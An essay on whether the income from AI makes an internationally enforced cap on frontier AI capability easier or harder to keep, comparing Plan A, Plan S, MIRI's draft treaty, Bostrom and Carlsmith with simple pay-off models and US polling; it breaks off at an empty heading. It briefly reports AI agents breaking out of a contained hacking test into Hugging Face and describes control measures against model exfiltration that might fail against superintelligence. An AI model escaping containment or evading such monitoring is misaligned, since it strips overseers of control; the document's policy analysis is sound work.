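# How the economic usefulness of AI affects whether a limit on its capability can last

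## What is a capability hold, and what would it take for one to last?

A capability hold is a deliberate, enforced stop to increases in the capability of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People may keep using existing systems during a hold. Most advocates expect companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, before anyone knows how to align it. Aligning an AI means making sure it pursues the goals people intend, and a hold would give research on this time to catch up. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers fail if they do not have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe.

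Holds differ in the level of capability at which they stop AI. An early cap stops it well below the ability of human experts across most work, or as soon as governments can agree to stop it. A near-human hold stops it later, when AI does most work about as well as human experts but is not superintelligent. People mostly argue about this choice on technical grounds, such as which systems humans can still control and which are worth studying. The level also determines how much the world earns from AI during the hold, and therefore who has reason to defend the hold or end it.

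A capability hold stops AI capability from rising but lets firms put existing systems to as many new uses as they like. It differs from a deployment ban, which would stop people from using AI, and from a slowdown, in which capability keeps rising at a lower speed. The word "pause" is too broad to be helpful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses it to include the case where the leading company spends its lead on extra safety work. That pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. A hold binds every developer at the frontier, including those who would rather carry on, and has no such natural end. Actual proposals mix these categories. For example, Plan A, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, begins as a slowdown and becomes a hold at near-human capability after about five years.

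### Adopting a hold and keeping it

After adopting a hold, governments have to keep it every year, under new leaders and with new information about what they are giving up, and the motive that brought a country in may not keep it there. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A but is not a co-author, in effect gives an example in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). China might agree to joint regulation partly because it is losing the race to the United States, so an enforced tie would suit it. The plan then lets lagging companies and countries catch up with the leaders. By the time capability stops rising, China would already have much of what it joined for and would need another reason to stay.

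A hold can fail abruptly through breakout, when a party leaves it, openly or in secret, to build more capable AI. It can also fail through "deal decline", in which the treaty either dissolves outright or slowly loses most of its effect while formally remaining in force.

How hard a hold is to keep depends a good deal on what sort of game the parties are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a deal needs outside enforcement to survive. Carlsmith thinks AI may be closer to a stag hunt, in which the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first runs a 50% risk of human extinction, and the risk is 60% if its rival gets there first. If both go slowly, the eventual risk falls to 10%. Racing is the better reply to a rival who races, but if the rival holds, racing adds 40 percentage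 points of extinction risk in return for a better position if humanity survives, a trade that a government could easily decline.

Carlsmith chose the numbers for illustration, and he adds that the game changes if one player does not believe in the danger, because that player would race whatever the other did and would not want a deal. The example also leaves out income from AI. A government that earns a lot from AI at the held level, or expects to earn far more from the next step, faces different pay-offs, and those pay-offs change with the capability level.

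Whether countries adopt a hold, and whether it lasts, depends on the support of governments, companies and their investors, and the public. Governments sign the deal and enforce it. Under Plan A, each country polices its own companies and the other countries check, with no single world regulator. The companies own most of the relevant computing power and employ most of the people who know how to use it, so a hold is at risk if they work to undermine it, even when it is law. A review of the plan, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that the leading AI companies will dislike the plan because it cuts their market share, mainly by making them publish their research.

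The public has influence through elections, at least in the United States, and through how people react to changes in their jobs and incomes. According to the same review, Plan A's limit on the number of robots could split American politics, with Democrats wanting a strict limit to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a loose one to create wealth.

These groups may have different amounts of influence over whether a hold is adopted and whether it lasts. A frightened government could probably push a hold through over industry's objections and ahead of public opinion. Keeping it would be harder. A deal that ran from 2030 to 2040 would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, and the fear that produced it would be years old.

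### Usefulness and danger are different scales

The usefulness of an AI system is what people would give up to keep it. Its danger is the harm it could do, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The two tend to rise together because the same skills serve both. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability that was meant to be contained. An agent that can navigate an unfamiliar computer system without help is also worth a lot to a software firm.

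But Bostrom points out that the danger can come before the benefits. Systems close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas) might spread the means to make biological weapons or run swarms of armed drones soon after they appear, while the medicines they help discover still have to pass clinical trials and reach patients. If death rates change sharply around that time, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall.

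AI keeps becoming more useful after its capability stops growing, because firms take years to reorganise around a new tool. In a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, forecasts that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would transform the economy over 20 years on the scale of the internet. So the benefits in hand, meaning what an actor gains each year from AI at the held level, are probably lowest on the day a hold begins.

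Danger may also increase suddenly while usefulness increases gradually. Plan A relies on control, which means keeping AIs in guarded data centres with connections too slow to smuggle a model out, and having AIs from other companies and countries watch what they do. Alexander thinks this can work for AIs at the level of top human experts but would fail against a superintelligence. If he is right, the danger changes in kind at some point above expert level, even though the next model just looks like a better product. Nobody knows where that point is, and customers and investors would have no particular reason to notice it.

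### Where AI stands in late 2026

METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tests are unreliable beyond that point. Customers are paying for this ability. In "Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says" (August 2026), Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July.

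The effect on the rest of the economy is much less clear. McKinsey found in "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

An "early" cap is therefore early only compared with what might follow. A cap agreed today would hold AI at the level of systems that already do hours of skilled work unaided. Most firms have yet to turn that ability into profit, so much of the benefit would arrive during the hold.

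However, nobody is about to agree to one today. In the AI 2040 scenario, the AI Futures Project's year-by-year story of Plan A, the arrangements needed for a deal are not ready until 2030. Kokotajlo's own median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If that is roughly right, a cap signed "as soon as possible" in 2029 or 2030 might hold AI not far below the near-human level, and the two kinds of hold would differ much less than they seem to now.

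### Where the main proposals would stop

The best-known plans differ considerably. Besides Plan A, the AI Futures Project describes an alternative, Plan S, in which governments immediately halt the growth of capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted an international agreement that would do much the same. Bostrom and Carlsmith offer something closer to a rule for when to wait than to a treaty.

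| Proposal | Level | Length | What stays permitted | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Roughly whatever exists at signing | Open-ended | Current AI applications that are safe | When people can build superintelligence safely |
| Plan S | Whatever exists at signing | At least three to five years | Existing systems, but almost no frontier research | By broad consensus, followed by very slow scaling |
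| Plan A | Top human experts at almost all tasks | About five years, after about five of controlled scaling | Commercial use, under limits on growth | On very high confidence in alignment |
| Bostrom | AGI, built but not fully deployed | Months to a few years | Testing and safety work on the finished system | When more waiting costs more than it saves |
| Carlsmith | Each new level in turn | As long as each step needs | Safety research and steps that pass review | Step by step, with no single end date |

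MIRI's draft agreement relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, track AI chips to check that the limit is followed, and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. The agreement has no expiry date. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's two most prominent figures, also want a treaty of unlimited duration, but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay.

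Plan S has two versions, so people arguing about it may mean different things. In the first, all major nations ban AI research, computer scientists come to regard it as biologists regard human cloning, and progress runs at least ten times slower than before, for no stated period. The plan's preferred version is a milder halt of at least three to five years, after which development is meant to continue to expert-level AI and then superintelligence, much more slowly than in Plan A. *Plan A by AI 2040* makes the fair objection to the first version that a taboo would not be enough. The border between legitimate and forbidden research would be fuzzy, and slowing progress tenfold would take intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance.

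Plan A is the most detailed of the five. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the deal a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records and their heavy electricity use, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. The project estimates that this would catch about 98.5% of existing chips. Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, companies must publish their research, including training methods, but the data centres that serve customers stay private.

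In the scenario, the limit on AI capability stops moving in the mid-2030s, when the benefits are already enormous. Output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments use tradable permits for computing power to keep growth to one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, and a "citizen's dividend" supports everyone. Alexander gives its value as $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. These figures come from the scenario's economic model and deserve some suspicion. The sympathetic reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* would guess at growth of 30% to 60% a year, though even that would have no precedent in a large economy.

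Meanwhile, the expert-level AIs work on alignment. In the scenario, they succeed around 2040, but the plan allows the hold to continue indefinitely if the problem is still unsolved then. The authors don't plan on a longer wait mainly because they fear the deal would collapse first. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the odds of governments adopting Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate once.

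Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly to AGI, then waiting a little before deploying it in full. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations to later work. In his simplest model of timing, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. People go on dying of ordinary causes during the wait, but safety work cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by a fixed share each year. If that share is a tenth, then under his formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. This takes a little over nine years from a starting risk of 50%, and about eight months from 20%.

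His fuller model shortens the wait in most cases. Safety work should go fastest in the first weeks and months after the real system exists, because researchers can then study it directly, and should stay fast for perhaps another year before the easy gains run out. Most people who want a hold would find a launch at 19% monstrous, largely because he leaves future generations out of the calculation and they would not. His point about timing does not depend on that choice. A year of waiting may improve safety more late in development than early, which is an argument for a hold at near-human capability even for people who would wait far longer than he would.

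Carlsmith thinks the decision whether to proceed has to be made again at each level of capability. He wants a regime that can stop dangerous development (a red light), allow the next step once developers have shown it to be safe (a green light), and leave room for alignment research throughout. Within a country, he would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear standards, with safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He complains that proposals to shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely deal only with the red light. He also worries that international versions of restraint would concentrate power over AI in few hands.

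The public would experience these designs very differently. Under Plan A, people have years to get used to the income from expert-level AI before anyone asks them to forgo the next step. Under Bostrom's scheme, the held system is finished but largely out of public use, so the public sees little benefit from it and a very large one just out of reach. Such a hold would be hard to defend for a decade, though he proposes a much shorter one. Under Carlsmith's regime, people have to defend a procedure, with no memorable line to rally around, and companies can lobby again at each approval.

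### Two hypotheses about benefits

One view is that benefits build support for a hold. People who receive a dividend, cheap goods and better medicine from AI at the held level have something to protect, and they need not feel that caution has made them poor. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that Plan S is probably less stable politically because growth under it would be much slower, and that the dividend in Plan A removes some important political risks. Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, also promises plenty when he presents the plan. He told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and argued that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

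The rival view is that benefits build pressure to scale. People who have seen AI cure some diseases will want it to cure others. Firms that have grown rich at the held level will have the money to lobby for a higher one and the equipment to reach it. Kokotajlo concedes that computing power would keep accumulating during the deal, so a race that resumed after a breakdown might start with ten or even a hundred times as much of it. This is part of the overhang, the stock of computing power and unused methods that builds up during a hold and would speed progress if the hold ended. Some critics of Plan A add that stopping at once would draw an obvious line that everybody can see and expect others to respect, and that capability would cross that line under a deal that lets it rise for five years.

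A small calculation helps show where the two views differ. Let *B* be a party's current benefits, *G* the extra yearly benefit it expects from the next step in capability, and *q* the chance that breaking out makes it lose everything, through retaliation or a catastrophe. Breaking out is worthwhile on average if (1 − *q*)(*B* + *G*) is greater than *B*, or equivalently if *G*/*B* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*). The next step therefore has to be worth more than everything the party already has if *q* is one half, but only about 11% as much if *q* is one tenth.

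If *q* is zero, a country can leave without losing what it has, so any gain is enough reason to leave, however large *B* is. Even when *q* is substantial, greater usefulness doesn't settle the matter, because a higher level that doubles both *B* and *G* leaves their ratio unchanged. The first hypothesis holds only if *B* grows faster than *G* as the level rises, or if breakout puts *B* at real risk. Plan A proposes to create that risk by having the data centres that countries build after the deal destroyed if it breaks down, so that a party that left would lose much of the equipment that had been making it rich.

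## Does a more useful AI make people keener to stop there or to go further?

The chance *q* in that calculation combines the risk that going further ends in catastrophe with the risk that the other parties punish whoever leaves the hold. Both are reasons to stay, but they change differently as AI becomes more useful, so it helps to consider them separately.

Suppose an actor, such as a government or a company, believes that going further would destroy everything with probability *p*, and that for now nobody punishes it for leaving. By the earlier condition, with *p* in place of *q*, it stays if *p* is above *G*/(*B* + *G*), where *B* is again the benefits it already has and *G* is the extra it expects from going further.

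These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured *B* or *G* for a real hold. At an early cap, let *B* be 10 and *G* be 90. Going further would multiply the actor's benefits by ten, so only a believed risk above 90% deters it. At a near-human hold, let *B* be 100 and *G* be 300. The gain from going further is now more than three times as large, but the actor also has ten times as much to lose. Going further would only multiply its benefits by four, so a believed risk above 75% is enough to deter it.

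Few people with power over AI think the risk is anywhere near that high. A LessWrong essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, collects what the heads of AI companies have said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given figures of 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero". An actor with similar beliefs would leave either hold unless something besides its income kept it there.

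### Adding a cost of leaving

An actor that breaks a hold loses something even if no catastrophe follows. It may face penalties, years of lobbying, or the expense of building in secret. Let *F* be this loss, assumed to be the same wherever the hold is set. The actor now breaks the hold only if (1 − *p*)(*B* + *G*) − *F* > *B*.

Suppose *F* is 50. At an early cap with *B* = 10, an actor expects only 15 from the next step and puts the risk at 2%. Leaving would bring it 24.5 on average, or −25.5 after subtracting *F*, so it stays and keeps its 10. At a near-human hold with *B* = 100 and *G* = 300, another actor puts the risk at 20%. Leaving would bring it 320 on average, or 270 after subtracting *F*. That is far more than the 100 it has, so it leaves, even though its estimate of the risk is ten times the first actor's.

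The actors in those two cases hold different beliefs, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Going back to the original values of *B* and *G* and changing only *F* gives these thresholds:

| Fixed cost *F* | Risk that deters at an early cap (*B* = 10, *G* = 90) | Risk that deters at a near-human hold (*B* = 100, *G* = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 75% |
| 20 | 70% | 70% |
| 50 | 40% | 62.5% |
| 90 | Any | 52.5% |

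Once the fixed cost passes 20, the early cap becomes the easier one to keep. Which cap is easier to keep therefore depends heavily on whether the cost of leaving grows with what the actor has. A fine written into a treaty stays the same, but the cost of a trade embargo grows because it takes a share of income, and so does the cost of losing data centres, which Plan A threatens to destroy. If the cost is always the same share of *B*, the near-human hold keeps its advantage however large that share is.

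Both absolute and proportional stakes probably matter in real politics. Lobbying seems to depend on absolute stakes, since a firm that could gain 300 from a rule change will spend more to get it than a firm that could gain 15, whatever either already earns. A voter deciding whether to risk a comfortable income is more likely to weigh the possible gain in proportion to that income. So a hold at near-human capability could satisfy voters even while firms lobby very hard to end it.

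The early cap in the first example also survives because the actor's estimate of *G* is modest. The actor expected 15 because it looked only one model ahead. Suppose it instead looks ahead to near-human AI worth 100 a year and then superintelligence worth 400, with a 2% risk in reaching the first and a 20% risk in going from there to the second. Leaving now brings it 0.98 × 0.8 × 400, or about 314, less the 50, so it leaves at once. An early cap is therefore fairly safe when people see AI as a decent product that will get somewhat better, but people who believe the forecasts that led its advocates to propose it have a reason to leave. The advocates' own warnings can add to this problem, because warning people about superintelligence usually means telling them how powerful it would be.

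### Does the appeal of more wealth fade?

In the model so far, every extra unit of benefit is worth the same, but people don't value money that way. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out what happens without that assumption. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly chance of human extinction, and society chooses how long to run it.

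His answer depends on how much people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. He puts the ratio at about six for the average American, valuing the year of life at $250,000 and the consumption at $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because another year of a good life is worth more and another purchase is worth less. Society should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it should stop at a ratio of ten.

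The more quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines, the less people's consumption has to grow before the ratio climbs from six to ten. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, Jones's society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. He then raises the coefficient of risk aversion from one to two, which caps the satisfaction consumption can bring. Society now stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society never runs the AI under either assumption.

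Jones says he made up the extinction risks, but his result still matters for a hold because it shows how people could accept less risk as they get richer. If utility has a ceiling, his formula implies that an average American today would accept at most a 14% chance of death in exchange for unlimited consumption. At twice today's consumption the limit is 7%, and at ten times it is 1.4%. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, when Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10% or more, would therefore gamble today and refuse once their income had doubled. This is the best theoretical argument for a near-human hold, since Plan A's economy would double incomes within a couple of years. But the argument depends on the ceiling, because with logarithmic utility a large enough gain in consumption would justify any risk short of certain death.

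Jones also finds an exception for longer life. Better health doesn't lose its appeal the way consumption does, because it comes "in the same units" as the risk. Bostrom's simplest rule has the same form as the model above, with years in place of money. By this rule, a person who has 40 years left, or 1,400 after superintelligence, should accept any risk of death below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk falls to a third. Even if medicine doubled the 40 years to 80 while AI was held at its limit, the highest acceptable risk in the 1,400-year case would fall only from 97% to 94%.

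This makes a plateau look rather weak against the promise of a cure for ageing. However, the rule compares launching now with never launching, and most holds only delay the launch. Bostrom's analysis of timing is more favourable to them. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of dying first than they now face in ten. New medicines would therefore do more than new gadgets to help a hold last, because fewer people would die while waiting.

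Even if a plateau brings large gains on average, *B* is small for anyone who doesn't share in them. Jones and Bostrom both point out that poor people have less to lose and should accept a bigger gamble, and Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick.

### When two rivals watch each other

An actor deciding whether to leave also has to guess what its rivals will do. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common assumption that a race like this is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already called the race a "trust dilemma" in *The Manhattan Trap*.

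In Carlsmith's example, rushing while a rival holds back cuts the chance of survival from 90% to 50%. For that to be worthwhile, a world led by your own country would have to be at least 1.8 times as good as a shared one. If a shared world is worth the average of a world you lead and a world your rival leads, then rushing is worthwhile only if a world your rival leads is less than a ninth as good as one you lead. Some governments may well believe this about their rivals, but it is a strong assumption.

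For everyone else, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but it is hard for each to be sure that the other will hold back. Carlsmith adds that a government's assumptions can become self-fulfilling, because if each side announces that the other will obviously defect, each has a good reason to defect.

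His example can be extended to include income from AI during the hold. Suppose a shared world is worth 1, a world your country leads is worth 1.5 and a world the rival leads is worth 0.5, and each side would win an open race half the time. Your country should then hold if it thinks there is at least a 65% chance that the rival will hold too. If income from AI makes the shared world a fifth more valuable, the required chance falls to 45%. This helps because governments rarely trust each other much. But if a more useful AI also makes the winner's world a fifth more valuable, the required chance goes back up to 66%.

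In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar result with a much more careful model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of disaster, which would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is moderate, racing and restraint are both stable, as in a stag hunt. If it is high, racing all the time is not stable, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows down.

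Two levels of danger from racing separate these cases. Let *α* be the proportional rise in a firm's profit from its own progress, *β* the proportional fall from its rival's progress, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. Restraint can last if a measure of the danger is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and constant racing stops being stable when it exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so visible progress on safety makes restraint much easier to sustain.

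Neither boundary depends on the level of profit, so multiplying both firms' profits by a hundred would change nothing. This is the relative view of stakes in its purest form, and it depends on Fudenberg and Koh's stated assumption that development has no direct cost. A fixed cost of racing would make the level of profit matter. Their model also can't show which level of capability is best for a hold, because it assumes that the proportional gain from progress is the same at every level. Restraint in the model means steadily increasing capability in step with safety research, which is closer to Plan A's first five years than to its second five.

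### How bad is catastrophe, and who believes in it?

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that a race turns into a stag hunt once the racers believe the risk of doom exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay assigns no value to a mutual pause, so it leaves out the benefits people already get from AI. The model at the start of this section understates the harm of extinction by counting it only as a loss of income.

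With both put back and no fixed cost, the actor stays if it believes the risk is above *G*/(*B* + *G* + *D*), where *D* is how much worse extinction is than ending up with nothing. Extinction is equally bad whether it follows an early cap or a near-human hold, so let *D* be 900 in both cases. The early cap then survives if the actor believes the risk is above 9%, while the near-human hold survives only if it believes the risk is above 23%. This reverses the earlier ranking, even without a fixed cost of leaving. For people who think extinction is far worse than poverty, the decision to stay at a given level of risk depends mainly on the absolute size of the gain from going further, and a richer plateau adds little reason to stay.

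This seems to contradict Jones, who finds that richer people gamble less. The results differ because of *G*. In Jones's model, the next step matters less to people who are already rich, because it offers them more of what they already have. In the example with *D*, the next step from a near-human hold is worth over three times as much as the next step from an early cap. Which limit looks better therefore depends on what people think superintelligence would give them. The near-human hold looks better if they expect more consumption, and the early cap looks better if they expect something that doesn't lose its appeal, such as a cure for ageing or a lasting military lead.

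Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a loss of control must seem before states would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. When the loser can share some of the winner's gains, both thresholds fall.

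The model's assumptions favour a moratorium more than they may appear to. A country that pauses can still build superintelligence later, without risk, so pausing only delays the benefits. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the winner takes almost everything, a catastrophe hits everyone, and a higher risk of catastrophe makes rational rivals race under a wider range of conditions. This result fits the stag hunt better than it seems to, because fear restrains mainly those countries that expect others to hold back. A country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway can't escape the danger by staying behind.

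This assumes that the players believe in the danger, and Carlsmith cautioned that some may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if catastrophe is ignored, two players who always develop AI unsafely earn 68 each, while two who always play safe earn 59 each. An actor who thinks the risk of ruin is below about 13% therefore sees no dilemma, because it expects racing to be better for everyone. In the model with a fixed cost, an actor with *p* = 0 leaves whenever *G* is greater than *F*, so only a cost of leaving will hold it back.

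Beliefs about *p* may also shift during the hold. Ten years of profitable, well-behaved AI could persuade people that the warnings were exaggerated, even if the next step were as dangerous as ever. This is more likely under a near-human hold than under an early cap, because AI that does most of the world's work would give people more daily evidence that AI is safe. But a serious accident would also affect beliefs more under a near-human hold.

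### How long does a plateau keep paying?

The model treats *B* as fixed, although it should grow during a hold as more firms adopt AI. Adoption has been slow so far. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (August 2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's "AI and Employment" (August 2026). At that pace, it would take almost another ten years to reach 80%. The large firms in McKinsey's survey are moving about twice as fast. The share expanding their use of AI agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise.

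These figures may mean that most of the gains from existing AI are still to come. If *B* at the early cap grew by a fifth each year, it would rise from 10 to about 62 in ten years. With *G* still at 90 and no fixed cost, the minimum believed risk that would keep the actor in the hold would fall from 90% to 59%. An early cap would then become easier to keep over time, provided it survived the first few years.

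Jones cites a suggestion by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson that AI might slow growth at first while firms reorganise, much as happened with electricity and computers. A government that had just agreed to a hold would find it hard to persuade people that the hold hadn't caused the slowdown.

The other reading, which is less favourable to an early cap, is that profits may not have moved because today's AI isn't reliable enough to change most businesses, and firms are waiting for something better. In that case *B* would level off at a low figure, and frustrated customers would have a reason to want the next model. The survey results are consistent with both readings. They also don't show how fast firms would adopt AI under a freeze, because AI kept improving while the Census Bureau and McKinsey were collecting their data. A freeze would remove one reason to adopt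 AI, but it would also remove a reason to delay buying until the next release.

At a near-human level, the benefits of AI should arrive after a much shorter lag, because AI that can do most expert work can also do much of the work of reorganising a firm around it. But the benefits might also stop growing sooner, leaving people with a high but flat income and a long wait for the hold to end. Plan A's limit on growth happens to help with this, because governments would ration computing power through permits. That would spread the boom over several years, when it might otherwise end before the hold does.

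## Would the public defend a hold that brings it visible benefits?

The calculations so far describe actors, such as governments and companies, that can at least guess what they earn from AI and what the next step would bring. Most voters can't make that guess. They also don't decide when a country leaves a hold, but they can remove politicians who break a popular hold or keep an unpopular one, so their view of the benefits matters too.

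### What Americans think about the pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults, run by the research centre AP-NORC in late September 2026, in which 64% called the pace too fast and 8% called it too slow. Majorities of both parties said it was too fast, at 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A YouGov poll in July had similar results, with 63% saying too fast and 2% too slow. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) gives a figure of 71% from a poll YouGov ran with *The Economist* in May. The eight-point gap between the two YouGov polls, taken within a few months of each other, is a reason not to rely on any one figure.

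People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. Other pollsters have come closer to asking about policy. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competition with China. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned its own survey. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how they feel about AI in general.

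| Survey | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 (Pew Research Center) | Feeling more concerned or more excited about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Gallup, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast |
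| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Supporting or opposing an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |

Only the last of these is about anything like a hold, and its wording encourages support, since few people want to oppose proof of safety. The Gallup and Fox questions are more useful here because they mention a cost. Support for caution doesn't seem to fall when a cost is mentioned, and Gallup's sponsor had no obvious interest in that result. But a "careful approach" is much less demanding than a stop, and the Gallup question also includes data security, which is popular on its own.

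The stated drawbacks, slower progress and a stronger China, are also remote because they affect the country as a whole, whereas a long hold might deprive a particular person of a pay rise or a treatment for a parent's dementia. A fair test would split a sample at random, describe the same hold to everyone, and tell each group about a different personal loss. Comparing separate polls can't isolate the effect of these losses because the questions differ in too many other ways.

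People also look less cautious when a question puts the benefits first. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6% agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI, and 49.5% rejected the view that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits. A hold that lasted until 2040 would need many of these people to keep supporting it, and they would presumably want to know what the delay was meant to achieve.

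The Future of Life Institute survey separates expert-level AI from superhuman AI, and a near-human hold would stop progress roughly between the two. Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Someone who doesn't expect that has little reason to worry about the hold ending, because the danger still seems far off. A majority also expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually, and people who expect a limit to fail may not defend it, even if they dislike what would follow.

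### Do people who use AI want to limit it less?

Americans under 30 use AI chatbots more than adults overall, but they are also more likely to expect AI to affect society badly. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if benefits made people reluctant to limit AI. AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) summarises a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 66% of people under 30 used chatbots, against 49% of all adults, and 48% of the under-30s expected AI to affect society badly. The last figure was 40% for all adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

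Public opinion of AI has not improved as more people have used it. Chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) shows that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, and has since stayed within two points of that level. Other measures have got worse. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly 40% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Nearly half of adults under 30 said so.

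These comparisons don't show that using AI makes people want to limit it. Young people use AI more and also have more of their careers ahead of them, so the same person can have good reason both to welcome AI and to worry about it. Within an age group, heavy users may well be friendlier to AI than everyone else. Why people use AI also matters. A young programmer who uses it because her employer expects it may benefit little from it and worry about her job.

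So using AI hasn't by itself created much goodwill toward it, although a free chatbot is a small benefit compared with what Plan A is meant to provide. People who lived on a dividend from AI might feel very differently. Current surveys can't rule that out, but they are evidence against the assumption that people come to love a technology simply because they use it every day.

### Do people vote on it?

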